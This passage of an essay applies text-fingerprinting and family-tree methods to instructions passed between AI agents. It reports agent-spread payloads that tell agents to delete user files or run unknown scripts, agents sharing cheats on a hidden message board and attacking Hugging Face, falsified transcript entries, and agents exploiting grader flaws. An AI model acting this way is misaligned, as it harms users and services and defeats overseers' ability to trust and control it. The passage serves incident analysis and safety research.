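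A single recipient can do just as well by paraphrasing. Tom could rewrite the whole memo, or have a language model do it, and "send" or "return" would no longer matter. The author might instead give each recipient a different date or sum of money, since a paraphrase has to keep such facts to be useful. But then most recipients have false information, and two who compare copies will still notice the difference. The author could also make the marked phrases so vivid that a reporter will want to quote them exactly.

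### Codes that survive comparison

Tom and Lena couldn't see the six places where their copies agreed, so the leaked memo still has the wording they shared there. A *collusion-resistant fingerprinting code* assigns the versions so that this shared wording is enough to identify at least one of the colluders. Dan Boneh and James Shaw devised the best-known early code. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, explains and analyzes it.

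The code protects against any group of up to *c* recipients who combine their copies. The author can use the text they produce to identify at least one member of the group, though not necessarily all of them, with at most a small probability, ε, of being wrong. This guarantee depends on the *marking assumption* that the group can alter the marks only where its members' copies differ.

Some chance of error is unavoidable. Suppose Tom, Lena and Max each have a version, and a leaked copy has, at every place, the wording that at least two of them share. Any two of them could have made it without the third, because at every place at least one of the two has that wording. The author knows that at least two of the three are guilty but can't be certain that any particular one is.

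Boneh and Shaw's code gets around this with repetition and a secret order. For four recipients, it divides the places into three blocks. Each recipient's copy uses only one wording, 0 or 1, within a block.

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lena | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Max | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ida | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The author scatters the places of all three blocks through the text in an order only the author knows. When a copy leaks, the author sorts the places back into blocks and counts the 1s in each.

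Tom has 1s in block 1 and the other three have only 0s there, so those three couldn't have known that those places were marked. If the leaked copy has any 1s in block 1, Tom took part. In the same way, any 0 in block 3 shows that Ida took part.

Suppose block 1 of the leaked copy is all 0s and block 3 is all 1s. The share of 1s must then rise from 0% to 100% between them. If it jumps between blocks 1 and 2, the author can accuse Lena. Without her copy, the others couldn't have told those two blocks apart, because Tom has 1s in both, and Max and Ida have 0s in both. Since the places are scattered, any changes they made would have left the two blocks with about the same share of 1s. A jump between blocks 2 and 3 exposes Max for the same reason.

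The blocks must be long enough that a large jump is very unlikely by chance. Boneh and Shaw proved that 2*c*² log(2*c*/ε) places per block are enough. For groups of up to three (*c* = 3) and a 1% chance of error (ε = 0.01), that comes to 116 places per block with natural logarithms, or 348 in total. Two places would be enough to give four recipients different copies if nobody compared them.

When there are many recipients, the length of their code grows in proportion to *c*⁴ log *n*, where *n* is the number of recipients. *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, by Gábor Tardos, introduced a much shorter code, with length proportional to *c*² log(*n*/ε). Peikert and colleagues proved that no code can grow more slowly than *c*² as the group gets larger, at least when the permitted error is small enough. Doubling the size of the group therefore makes even Tardos's code about four times as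 long.

Tardos's original proof multiplied *c*² log(*n*/ε) by 100, and *Tardos code length experimental assessment* cites later work that reduced this to about 38. With 1,024 recipients and a 1% limit on the chance of accusing an innocent one, the cost is:

| Protection against | Places needed, original figure | Places needed, later figure |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 10 | 10 |
| Groups of two | 4,600 | 1,750 |
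| Groups of three | 10,400 | 3,900 |

A film or a piece of music has room for thousands of tiny marks, but a memo or a 350-word luck letter does not. Even a book-length report could hold that many only if its wording could be varied every few sentences without readers noticing.

The marking assumption is also much less likely to hold for text than for film. A person who rewrites every sentence changes the marks without finding them, so a code that can withstand three people comparing their copies may fail against one person who rewrites a copy with a language model.

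One advantage of text generated by a language model is that the model can build the marks into its choice of words from the start. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a scheme that combines a hidden watermark with a fingerprinting code to give each user's text its own code. If several users splice their texts together, the scheme can still trace the result to one of them, provided enough marked blocks survive. The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, but tracing time grows in proportion to that number, because the software compares the code it recovers with every user's code.

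## How language models change the text they pass on

Text moves between AI agents in three ways. Software can copy it, as when a program forwards a message or reloads an agent's notes. A language model can write it out again word for word. Or a model can restate it, as in a summary, a translation or a briefing for another agent.

| How the text moves | What changes | What is left for reconstruction |
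|---|---|---|
| Software copies it | nothing, unless the software cuts it short | dates and logs |
| A model reproduces it | an occasional word or line | inherited errors, if there are any |
| A model restates it | most of the wording | names, numbers and other details that survive |

A single instruction may be passed on in all these ways. An agent reads it in a message, writes it out in its notes, and a week later summarizes it for another agent. The software that saves and reloads the notes changes nothing, so any differences must arise when a model writes the notes or the summary.

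### When a model copies word for word

A model that copies a text generates every token, so it can make mistakes even when the original is in its context. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that training lowers the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee a perfect copy of a long passage. Training a model to be helpful and concise may also make it more likely to summarize. The paper recommends leaving exact copying to ordinary software.

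Language models have particular trouble copying repetitive text, and their errors resemble a scribe's eye-skip. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) describes a test in which leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly, but when the text was one character repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters in one case and 224 in another.

*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) found that models often fail to reproduce long passages exactly, with errors concentrated inside the passage and near its edges. The two main kinds of error are replacing a word with a plausible alternative and continuing past the end of the passage.

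A plausible word substitution shared by two texts is weak evidence that one was copied from the other, because two agents running on the same model could easily make the same substitution independently. An overrun, where the agent copies past the end of the intended passage, may be more useful. If the extra words come from the next line of the source document, they show which document the agent was copying, and later copies may inherit them.

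Errors also cluster. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* reviews research in which, once 15% of an answer was wrong, only about half of what followed was right. Most tree-building methods assume that features change independently, so they would count one run of errors as many separate mutations.

### Texts that drift toward the same form

To study restatement, researchers use *transmission chains*, in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains starting from 20 texts written by people. They used six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and four open models from Meta and Mistral). In each chain, the task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran five chains for every combination of text, model and task,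 for a total of 1,800.

The researchers measured each text's length, reading difficulty, positive tone and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. They were looking for *attractors*, forms toward which texts drift from different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the starting value:

```
value after 50 steps      = I + s × starting value
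position of the attractor = I / (1 - s)
strength of the attractor = 1 - s      (for s between 0 and 1)
```

Suppose that after 50 steps, texts that started at 200 characters average 360, and texts that started at 1,000 average 520. The difference has shrunk from 800 characters to 160, so *s* is 0.2 and *I* is 320. The attractor is at 320/0.8, or 400 characters, and its strength is 0.8. Another 50 steps would bring the averages to 392 and 424. At a strength of 1, the starting length would not affect the final length.

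Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and nearly all texts soon had almost no toxicity. Attractors were strongest when the models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, so texts lost more of their original character when the task was looser. The direction of change could also depend on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

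Tree-building relies on lines of descent becoming less alike after they separate. Attractors break this assumption, because texts with different ancestors become more alike as they drift toward the same attractor. But two texts can have the same length and tone without sharing a phrase, so these results don't show that wording also converges.

### Wording that comes back

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models rephrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. They found that each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. On a scale where 1 means every version exactly matches the one two steps back, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B 0.60.

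In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back again repeatedly over six rounds.

Those seven sentences form a single chain with six changes, but parsimony would sort them into a "begin" group and a "start" group separated by one change. Reversals like these undermine shared changes as evidence of common descent. They also make the number of differences a poor guide to how many times a text has been copied, since the sixth version is identical to the original.

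The direction of copying also becomes harder to see. Wang and colleagues measured how easily a model could predict each version from the one before it, and vice versa. Predicting backward was much harder at first, but after several rounds both directions were about equally easy. Any clues to direction are therefore likely to come from the first few restatements.

Switching among four models or four versions of the request didn't stop the cycles. But the researchers kept the most probable of ten paraphrases at each step, which probably encouraged repetition. Geng and colleagues ran chains of 50 rounds and found that choosing words with some randomness, as agents usually do, produced many more distinct sentences. Some sentences still recurred, even when two models took turns.

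Longer texts repeated less often. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini repeatedly rephrase 450 paragraphs, whole paragraphs seldom repeated exactly within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did. An instruction several sentences long is therefore more likely than a single sentence to keep some record of its history.

### How drift creates false relatives

Suppose agents pass along two unrelated instructions. Instruction P is a request for passwords by Friday, and instruction Q is a request for an advertisement by Monday. An early copy and a late copy of each survive. Both instructions started as casual paragraphs, but as agents repeatedly restated them, both became formal numbered lists headed "Protocol".

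| Feature | Early P | Late P | Early Q | Late Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | passwords | passwords | advertisement | advertisement |
| Deadline | Friday | Friday | Monday | Monday |
| Layout | paragraph | list | paragraph | list |
| Heading | none | "Protocol" | none | "Protocol" |
| Tone | casual | formal | casual | formal |

A tree that groups the two copies of P together and the two copies of Q together needs one change each for the task and deadline and two each for the other three features, for a total of eight. A tree that groups the two late copies together and the two early copies together needs only seven, so parsimony leads to the wrong tree.

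This is the same error as long-branch attraction. Typists who independently make the same change do so partly by chance, but a model with an attractor pushes every line of descent in the same direction, so collecting more late copies doesn't correct the error.

An investigator can correct for this by passing unrelated texts through the same model, with the same request, for a similar number of hops. If those texts also become numbered lists headed "Protocol", the investigator can leave those features out of the comparison. The task and deadline would then give the right grouping, but they still wouldn't show that P and Q have a common ancestor, and in this case P and Q don't have one.

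### Which details survive

When restatement has replaced most of the wording, the details have to supply the evidence. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs, which wrote off a passing car. This is what happened to it when Llama-3.1-8B translated it into Thai and back:

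| Round trip | Who paid or received money | What the 50,000 was | What happened on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a lorry driver | value of the car, in pounds | a car was written off |
| 2 | a lorry driver | value of the car, in pounds | a car was damaged |
| 10 | a bus | a fine, in dollars | cars swerved off the road |
| 50 | a bus | compensation, in dollars | an explosion |
| 100 | a small car | compensation, in dollars | an explosion |

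The changes accumulate much as they do in luck letters. The dollars last from round 10 to round 100, and the explosion from round 50 to round 100. The bus appears in both version 10 and version 50, and the explosion in both version 50 and version 100, so an investigator with only these three versions could place version 50 between the other two. This supports the assumption that later copies inherit earlier changes, at least when the changes are this unusual.

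However, the rate of change varied greatly. In news stories, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast with translation through Thai as with translation through French. More restrictive instructions and less randomness reduced the damage. Methods such as UPGMA, which assume that every line of copies changes at the same rate, would therefore be unreliable for a text that different agents had translated or summarized in different ways.

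Newer models also introduce lasting errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields. Each model was asked to make a series of edits and to undo each one before the next. For example, one request was to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the following request was to merge them again. Each request started a new session, so only the document passed from one step to the next.

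| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

A score of 100 means the document came back with its content intact. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, and in later sessions the models built on them without pointing them out. Such errors suit tree-building well because they are distinctive and later copies keep them. But editing a ledger changes it far more than passing it on would, so these scores probably overstate how much an ordinary message changes. The error rate also depended on the material, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss.

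Strong models can relay information very accurately when that is all they have to do. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to rewrite it in full. With a strong model, the messages still supplied at least 97.3% of the expected answers after six hops. For every format except free prose, most of the small loss occurred when the first agent put the information into a message.

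If the first restatement makes most of the changes and later ones copy it accurately, all later copies will share those changes, which is good evidence that they descend from it. But the second and sixth restatements may be nearly identical, so an investigator can't tell from the text which came first.

Agents are less accurate when they pass on something they worked out themselves. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) checked such handoffs statement by statement and found that all six models it tested lost information. An instruction to send passwords somewhere is already written when an agent receives it, so the more accurate relays are probably a better guide to how it would change.

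### Instructions that ask to be passed on

*Mind Viruses*, by Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues, studies texts that, like chain letters, include a request to pass them on. The researchers call such a text a *payload* and call an agent infected when it adopts the payload and is likely to spread it. Some payloads were meant to promote an ideology, and others to prompt an action.

In the researchers' chain experiments, an infected agent met one new agent at a time, and the two could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the conversation, so the payload could survive only in the files the agents had written. Each agent had a file of notes and a "soul" file, which described its character and goals. The software inserted the soul file into the agent's instructions at the start of every session.

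The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop. The infection rate was the share of meetings that infected the new agent. One infected agent could infect several new agents, so the infections formed a tree.

The ideological payloads ran for up to ten hops. To see whether a payload could keep spreading after its message changed, the researchers counted an agent as infected if its files contained material it was likely to pass on, even if the ideology was gone. They measured the ideology separately by asking each infected agent questions designed to bring it out. A language model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of the ideology) to 2 (a clear sign).

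In some chains, the ideology faded while the infection rate held steady. One payload argued for AI rights, but its late copies kept only the idea of a chain of minds that acknowledge one another. Another promoted American dominance, but its late copies were about the type of processor and operating system the agents ran on. Some payloads kept their ideology mostly intact, but the researchers had to select for this.

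They also tried payloads for six ideologies developed in a different experiment, where agents worked together on a coding project. Two failed to infect even the first new agent, one lasted only a few hops, and three lasted all ten, with low scores that tended to fall along the chain.

The luck letters' instructions likewise outlasted their other details. An investigator who searched for mentions of American dominance would miss the late copies of that payload, and an investigator who had only the late copies would misjudge the original's purpose. The method works only if some features last from the root to the surviving copies, and the harmful content may not be one of them.

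Payloads also merged with what was already in the soul file. Agents started with the default file from OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, and were often reluctant to overwrite it. Late in one chain, an agent sent a message describing itself as "resourceful and direct", qualities that came from the default file.

When an agent adds phrases from its default file to a payload, the copy mixes two sources. Every agent with that file can add the same phrases, which can make unrelated payloads look related. An investigator who has the file can remove its wording before comparing the copies.

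### Payloads that demand exact copying

The researchers had a language model write many candidate payloads, tested how well they spread, and had the model revise the best ones. Many of the successful payloads included instructions for each agent to copy them in full. One also included an instance number, with instructions for each recipient to increase it by one.

An accurate counter shows how many times a text has been passed on but not which route it took, because two agents on different branches can both be seventh in line.

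Four payloads each contained an instruction to perform an action: creating a file with an advertisement, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. All four also included an instruction to copy them exactly, and their infection rates stayed nearly constant after the first few hops.

About 88% of infected agents stored the payload in the soul file, and these agents infected the other agent in 55% of their later meetings. Agents that stored it in another file infected the other agent in 17% of theirs, mostly because they didn't try to pass it on. Software reloads the soul file exactly, so any change in its text comes from an agent's editing or from the transfer to the next agent.

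The researchers ran these four payloads for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop, and deleted everything except the soul file between sessions. They calculated what share of each copy's 6-grams (six consecutive words or word pieces) also appeared in the original.

| Payload | Copies that survived to hop 20 |
|---|---|
| Altering a programming tool | mostly identical to the original |
| Deleting files | mostly identical to the original |
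| Running a script | kept only part of the original |
| Creating an advertisement | one group completely different, another closer to the original |

The identical copies, like the 470,000 identical Facebook posts, can't be put in order from their text. The altered copies are more promising, because several share changes that arose along the way. But the measure ignores missing text, so a copy that had lost its second half but was otherwise unchanged would still score 100%. An investigator would need to compare the copies themselves to build a tree.

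The researchers also ran 50 new meetings with each altered version to test how well it spread. Some versions of the script and advertisement payloads infected more agents than the originals did. This violates the assumption behind majority voting that no reading helps a text spread.

One surviving change was a growing list of the agents that had carried the payload, much like the names on the email petitions.

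### Shared vocabulary without a shared ancestor

Unrelated payloads often used the same vocabulary, mentioning protocols, resonance and consciousness, or referring to agents as "nodes" in a network. To find out why, the researchers compared payloads that had spread with new ones from the same model, Kimi K2.5.

| Theme | New payloads | Successful payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
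| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Agents as nodes | 86% | 79% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance, waves or echoes | 29% | 22% |
| A coming unity or convergence | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common before any payload had spread as afterwards, so they came largely from the model that wrote the payloads. Some also came from the request. When the researchers removed wording that hinted at lost memories, the share of payloads with themes of consciousness or persistence fell from 96% to 53%. Payloads could also spread without the themes, though removing the themes tended to weaken payloads with a harmful ideology.

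Other models produced much the same vocabulary. Protocols appeared in 86% to 100% of the payloads from Qwen, GLM-5, Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash, but in 27% of those from Llama 3.3. A mention of protocols is therefore almost useless as evidence that one payload descends from another, because models add the theme independently. A program that counted each theme as a shared mutation would link payloads that have separate origins.

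### Influence without recognizable wording

All these cases leave some text to compare, even if it is misleading. But *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's preference passed to other agents without any message mentioning it.

The experiment relied on odd associations inside a model. An agent instructed to love the number 613, for instance, became more likely to name the lion as its favorite animal. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those with the strongest effect on how likely the model was to name each of ten animals. They then gave one of those numbers to the first of six agents and asked it to spread its love of the number. Each agent talked only to the next one in the chain.

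Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favorite animal 200 times. They discarded the few conversations, fewer than 1%, in which someone had mentioned the target animal. They also ran the experiment with random numbers, because talking about any number could change the answers. The results for lions, averaged over ten linked numbers, were:

| Agent | "Lion" compared with random numbers |
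|---|---|
| First | 20.2 times as often |
| Second | 6.3 times |
| Third | 5.0 times |
| Fourth | 3.3 times |
| Fifth | 2.0 times |
| Sixth | 2.1 times |

The effect was less consistent for other animals. By the sixth agent, it was statistically significant for only three of the ten. In a separate test with three agents, the choice of number changed the accuracy of answers to factual questions by less than two percentage points.

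An investigator trying to learn why the sixth agent liked lions would find no earlier text about lions to compare. This breaks the method's most basic assumption, that whatever is passed on leaves a recognizable trace in the copies. The messages do contain the number, so someone who already suspected it could follow it back along the chain. But the number doesn't change from agent to agent, and its link to lions is specific to the model.

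The weakening preference is of limited use for ordering the agents. The fifth and sixth are practically indistinguishable even in averages over many conversations, and a single conversation would be a much poorer guide.

### Chains that could test the method

*Mind Viruses* has public transcripts that record which agent infected which, so they could be used to test reconstruction programs, like the hand-copied "Death-Psalm". A researcher could give a program the soul files from the 20-hop runs, hide the pairings, and see how much of the tree it recovers. Removing some of the files at random would show how quickly the program's accuracy falls as copies are lost.

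These chains would be easier to reconstruct than many real ones, because each new agent met only one infected agent and so couldn't combine two versions of a payload. They also include few cases where several long lines of restatement start from the same text.

The data that Perez and colleagues published would fill that gap. For each model and task, they ran five separate 50-step chains from each of 20 texts. A researcher could mix these chains and use a program to regroup them by starting text, first with the versions from step 1, then step 2, and so on. The step at which the program did no better than guessing would show how long common descent remains detectable for that model and task.

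## Tracing instructions among AI agents

In the transmission-chain experiments, the researchers knew which agent had passed a text to which. After a real incident, an investigator has only what the agents wrote and what the software happened to save. Four records from 2026 differ greatly in how much of this evidence they contain.

| Where | What the agents passed on | What survived |
|---|---|---|
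| Moltbook | an invitation to repost | public posts and their times |
| A German wiki | answers, links and tips for a timed task | the public edit history |
| A message board on an OpenAI server | messages, assignments and files | the messages and most of the agents' transcripts |
| A Google DeepMind experiment | a way to exploit a flaw in a grader | library files, messages and the agents' notes |

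### An invitation on Moltbook

Most posts of the invitation on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, came from seven automated accounts that all posted at equal rates, according to *Mind Viruses*. A few other agents reposted the invitation, but none of their reposts seems to have led to another. Someone who only counted posts might have thought the invitation was spreading from agent to agent.

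Seven accounts with the same rhythm probably have one operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes using four signs to look for shared operators among 27,270 Moltbook agents.

| Sign of a shared operator | How many |
|---|---|
| Identical posts under different names | 4,300 texts, posted 20,211 times |
| Activity in the same ten-minute periods | 160 pairs of agents |
| Names that differ only in a final number | 301 groups |
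| Replies to the agent's own posts | 1,183 agents |

3,734 agents (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs, but only 20 showed three or more. One sign alone is weak evidence. For example, two agents that run on the same default schedule can post at the same times.

The same command to create tokens of a cryptocurrency called CLAW appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. *Agents in the Wild* treats this as a single coordinated operation. However, such a command presumably has to follow a fixed format, so unconnected people who wanted the tokens would have posted the same text too.

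Dates and account names were more helpful with two spam campaigns that produced 7,179 posts between them. Both took place on January 31, 2026, and involved accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that one person probably controlled both.

People can also tell an agent what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looks for signs of this in the timing of posts, since software on a schedule posts more regularly than people do. It uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every 30 minutes scores 0. An agent that waits 5, 10 and then 75 minutes has the same average interval but scores about 1.1.

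A security breach that took Moltbook offline on January 31 made it possible to check this measure. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were restarting those agents by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* traces most of the posts that made the site famous, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humans, to accounts with strong signs of human prompting. Those posts would then originate with people whose instructions aren't in the public record.

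A family tree of the invitation would add little, because Holtz found that accounts on Moltbook copied repeated templates word for word. It would be more useful to compare the reposts by other agents. If one repost contained a change that first appeared in another repost, and not in the seven accounts' version, that would be evidence that the text had passed from one reposting agent to another. A list of contacts would be less useful. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed, where an agent could have read almost anything.

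### A wiki with a public edit history

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public wikis, most of them on a German wiki that people had almost stopped using. The agents identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They were looking up information online for a timed task and used the wiki to share answers, links and tips. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident, according to Clark's AI research newsletter (*Import AI 472*).

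The main evidence is the wiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters. Von Arx and her colleagues used it to rebuild all but a few of the pages that an administrator had deleted. They published the collection, and Willison (2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*) turned it into a database that anyone can search.

The history shows that the agents first wrote to the German wiki on May 24, mostly to post lists of links. On June 16 they began addressing messages to one another, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They stopped abruptly on June 22, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI.

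The wiki's history shows what the agents wrote but not what they read. On June 20 one agent posted a tip, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. The second agent probably got the tip from that post. To confirm this, an investigator would need the second agent's log, which would show whether it had opened the page, got the tip elsewhere or already known it. Only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning. Names on the wiki are also unreliable, because some agents impersonated its moderators.

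The history also doesn't show how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about it in training, so that new agents could go there from the start. This is speculation, but if it is right, the agents had a common source that no wiki page records. Agents with no contact with each other might also have looked in similar places. When the investigators asked a different model, Kimi K3, for forums and early wikis that agents might be able to write to, the software that this wiki appears to use was second on its list of wikis. The list doesn't explain why the agents chose this particular site, though.

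A text tree would be most useful for connecting the German wiki with the others, because each site's history covers only its own pages. If link lists on two sites contain the same mistyped address, for example, they probably have a common source. The wiki could also be used to test tree-building, because its edit history records how the pages developed.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages on an internal server. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had an impossible task, so they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

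OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises examining the evidence. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. With the transcripts, they could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. To check for gaps, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, and together they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity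 on the board.

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the board on the evening of July 8 by posting a request for help with its task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, apparently without PHASEONE10841's knowledge, and OpenAI says its agents had used similar boards in training since May.

PHASEONE10841 also misunderstood its own role. When other agents began posting, it reasoned that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time. An investigator who relied on that account would have concluded that the board had no founder.

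### Following assignments across the board

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task and a larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's work. METR removed part of this second agent's name and calls it PHASEONE[big]. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often gave parts of the work to others.

METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that came from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. Shared wording would be a poor way to find these links, because an agent asked to study the scoring may ask another only to check a particular file, and the two requests need not have a phrase in common.

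The attack on Hugging Face shows how many agents can contribute to the origin of one event.

| Time (UTC) | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| July 9, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | suggested asking for Hugging Face credentials, then posted about it |
| July 10, about 09:40 | 38148c | found working credentials and posted them |
| July 11, about 04:40 | 38148c | found a way to reach private data |
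| Soon afterwards | CURRENT | repeated this and posted its own version |
| Soon afterwards | MARB051 | posted an alert and set up a place to organize the work |
| July 11, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | gained deeper access and became a coordinator |

PHASEONE10841 raised the idea, 38148c made the attack possible, and the posts by CURRENT and MARB051 helped turn it into a mass effort. Even with the transcripts, some links are guesses. METR thinks 38148c was working on an assignment from MARB051, but the only evidence is that 38148c reasoned that it had to report to "MARB".

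### Copied and independent inventions

The transcripts also helped METR distinguish copying from independent repetition. Several agents created mailboxes, or folders where others could leave them messages.

| Mailbox | When the agent made it | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET | July 9, 21:13 | earliest known example, which nobody used |
| zzINBOX23619E | about five hours later | probably the agent's own idea |
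| zzINBOX_H3BLOSC | about eight hours after that | unknown |
| zzINBOX_CURR25167X | within minutes | the H3BLOSC mailbox |

The agent that made the second mailbox reasoned that it might introduce a new convention, so METR treats this as an independent invention. The agent that made the last mailbox had just opened the H3BLOSC mailbox and reasoned that it would use the same convention.

The names fit this history but are weak evidence for it on their own. The last three have "INBOX" where the first has "MAILBOX", and the last two share an underscore that the second lacks. However, "inbox" is an ordinary word, and the first name also has an underscore. Without the agents' reasoning, an investigator could easily have mistaken the first mailbox for the ancestor of the rest.

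The "zz" at the start of every message could also be mistaken for an inherited error, but the agents had a practical reason to use it. Their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. On the German wiki, an agent had a different practical reason for giving a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ", because an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Von Arx and colleagues think the two groups of agents were probably separate.

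### False entries and borrowed names

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries, which record a different action from the one the agent performed. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Its search missed other cases, including some by PHASEONE10841, and METR couldn't rule out better-hidden falsification.

The name on a message could also be wrong, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not which agent held the key. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

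METR's own analysis also introduced errors. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them, and these agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The agents sometimes overlooked data or reported differences that didn't exist. The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

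The board and transcripts already give the order of most messages, so a text tree would be more useful for the files than for the messages. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer. The files include programs that the agents shared. Programs accumulate distinctive lines as people or agents modify them, so a tree of their versions might show whose tools the other agents had adopted.

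### A grading flaw in a shared library

In an experiment by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 100 AI agents tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures under rules that forbade cheating. Software added every proof that passed the automatic grader to a library where all the agents could study it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

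In the first hour, the agents proved 37 of the conjectures. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes agents had used the flaw to get credit for false proofs of the other 34. Clark quotes the researchers' finding that the method spread first through the library and later through direct messages. Each false proof in the library was a common source for all the agents, but an agent that learned from one could add another, so chains of copying could also form.

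Only 14% of the agents cheated, while 24% objected and 62% never noticed. One of the objectors, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw existed, declined to use it, and posted a public warning that named the method. An investigator who searched for mentions of the method would find objectors as well as cheaters, and an agent that hadn't known the method could learn it from a warning like this.

The Next Web reports that the behavior appeared again in independent runs. Agents can evidently start cheating without learning it from another group, so prover-theta being first doesn't prove that all the others learned from it. A tree of the submitted proofs might help show which ones did. A file that repeats an arbitrary name from prover-theta's proof probably descends from it, but one that exploits the flaw in its own way may not.

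### Behavior that spreads without shared wording

Unlike these records, experiments can show exactly how much of agents' behavior is due to what they have read, because the researcher decides what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The agents had to write programs, but each program had one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

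In one experiment, Vaid showed some agents a working cheat without saying where it came from. The number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied programs would have missed the influence.

In another experiment, teams worked in rounds, and each agent could read what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those who saw a cheat that the grader had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A simple formula estimates how much of the cheating was due to exposure:

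```
                        rate if exposed - rate if not exposed
share due to exposure = -------------------------------------
                                  rate if exposed
```

This gives (94 − 4)/94, or 96%. The formula assumes that seeing a cheat never discourages an agent from cheating, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. The second assumption is doubtful because the teammates were real agents, so teams in which nobody had cheated may have had problems that were less tempting to cheat on.

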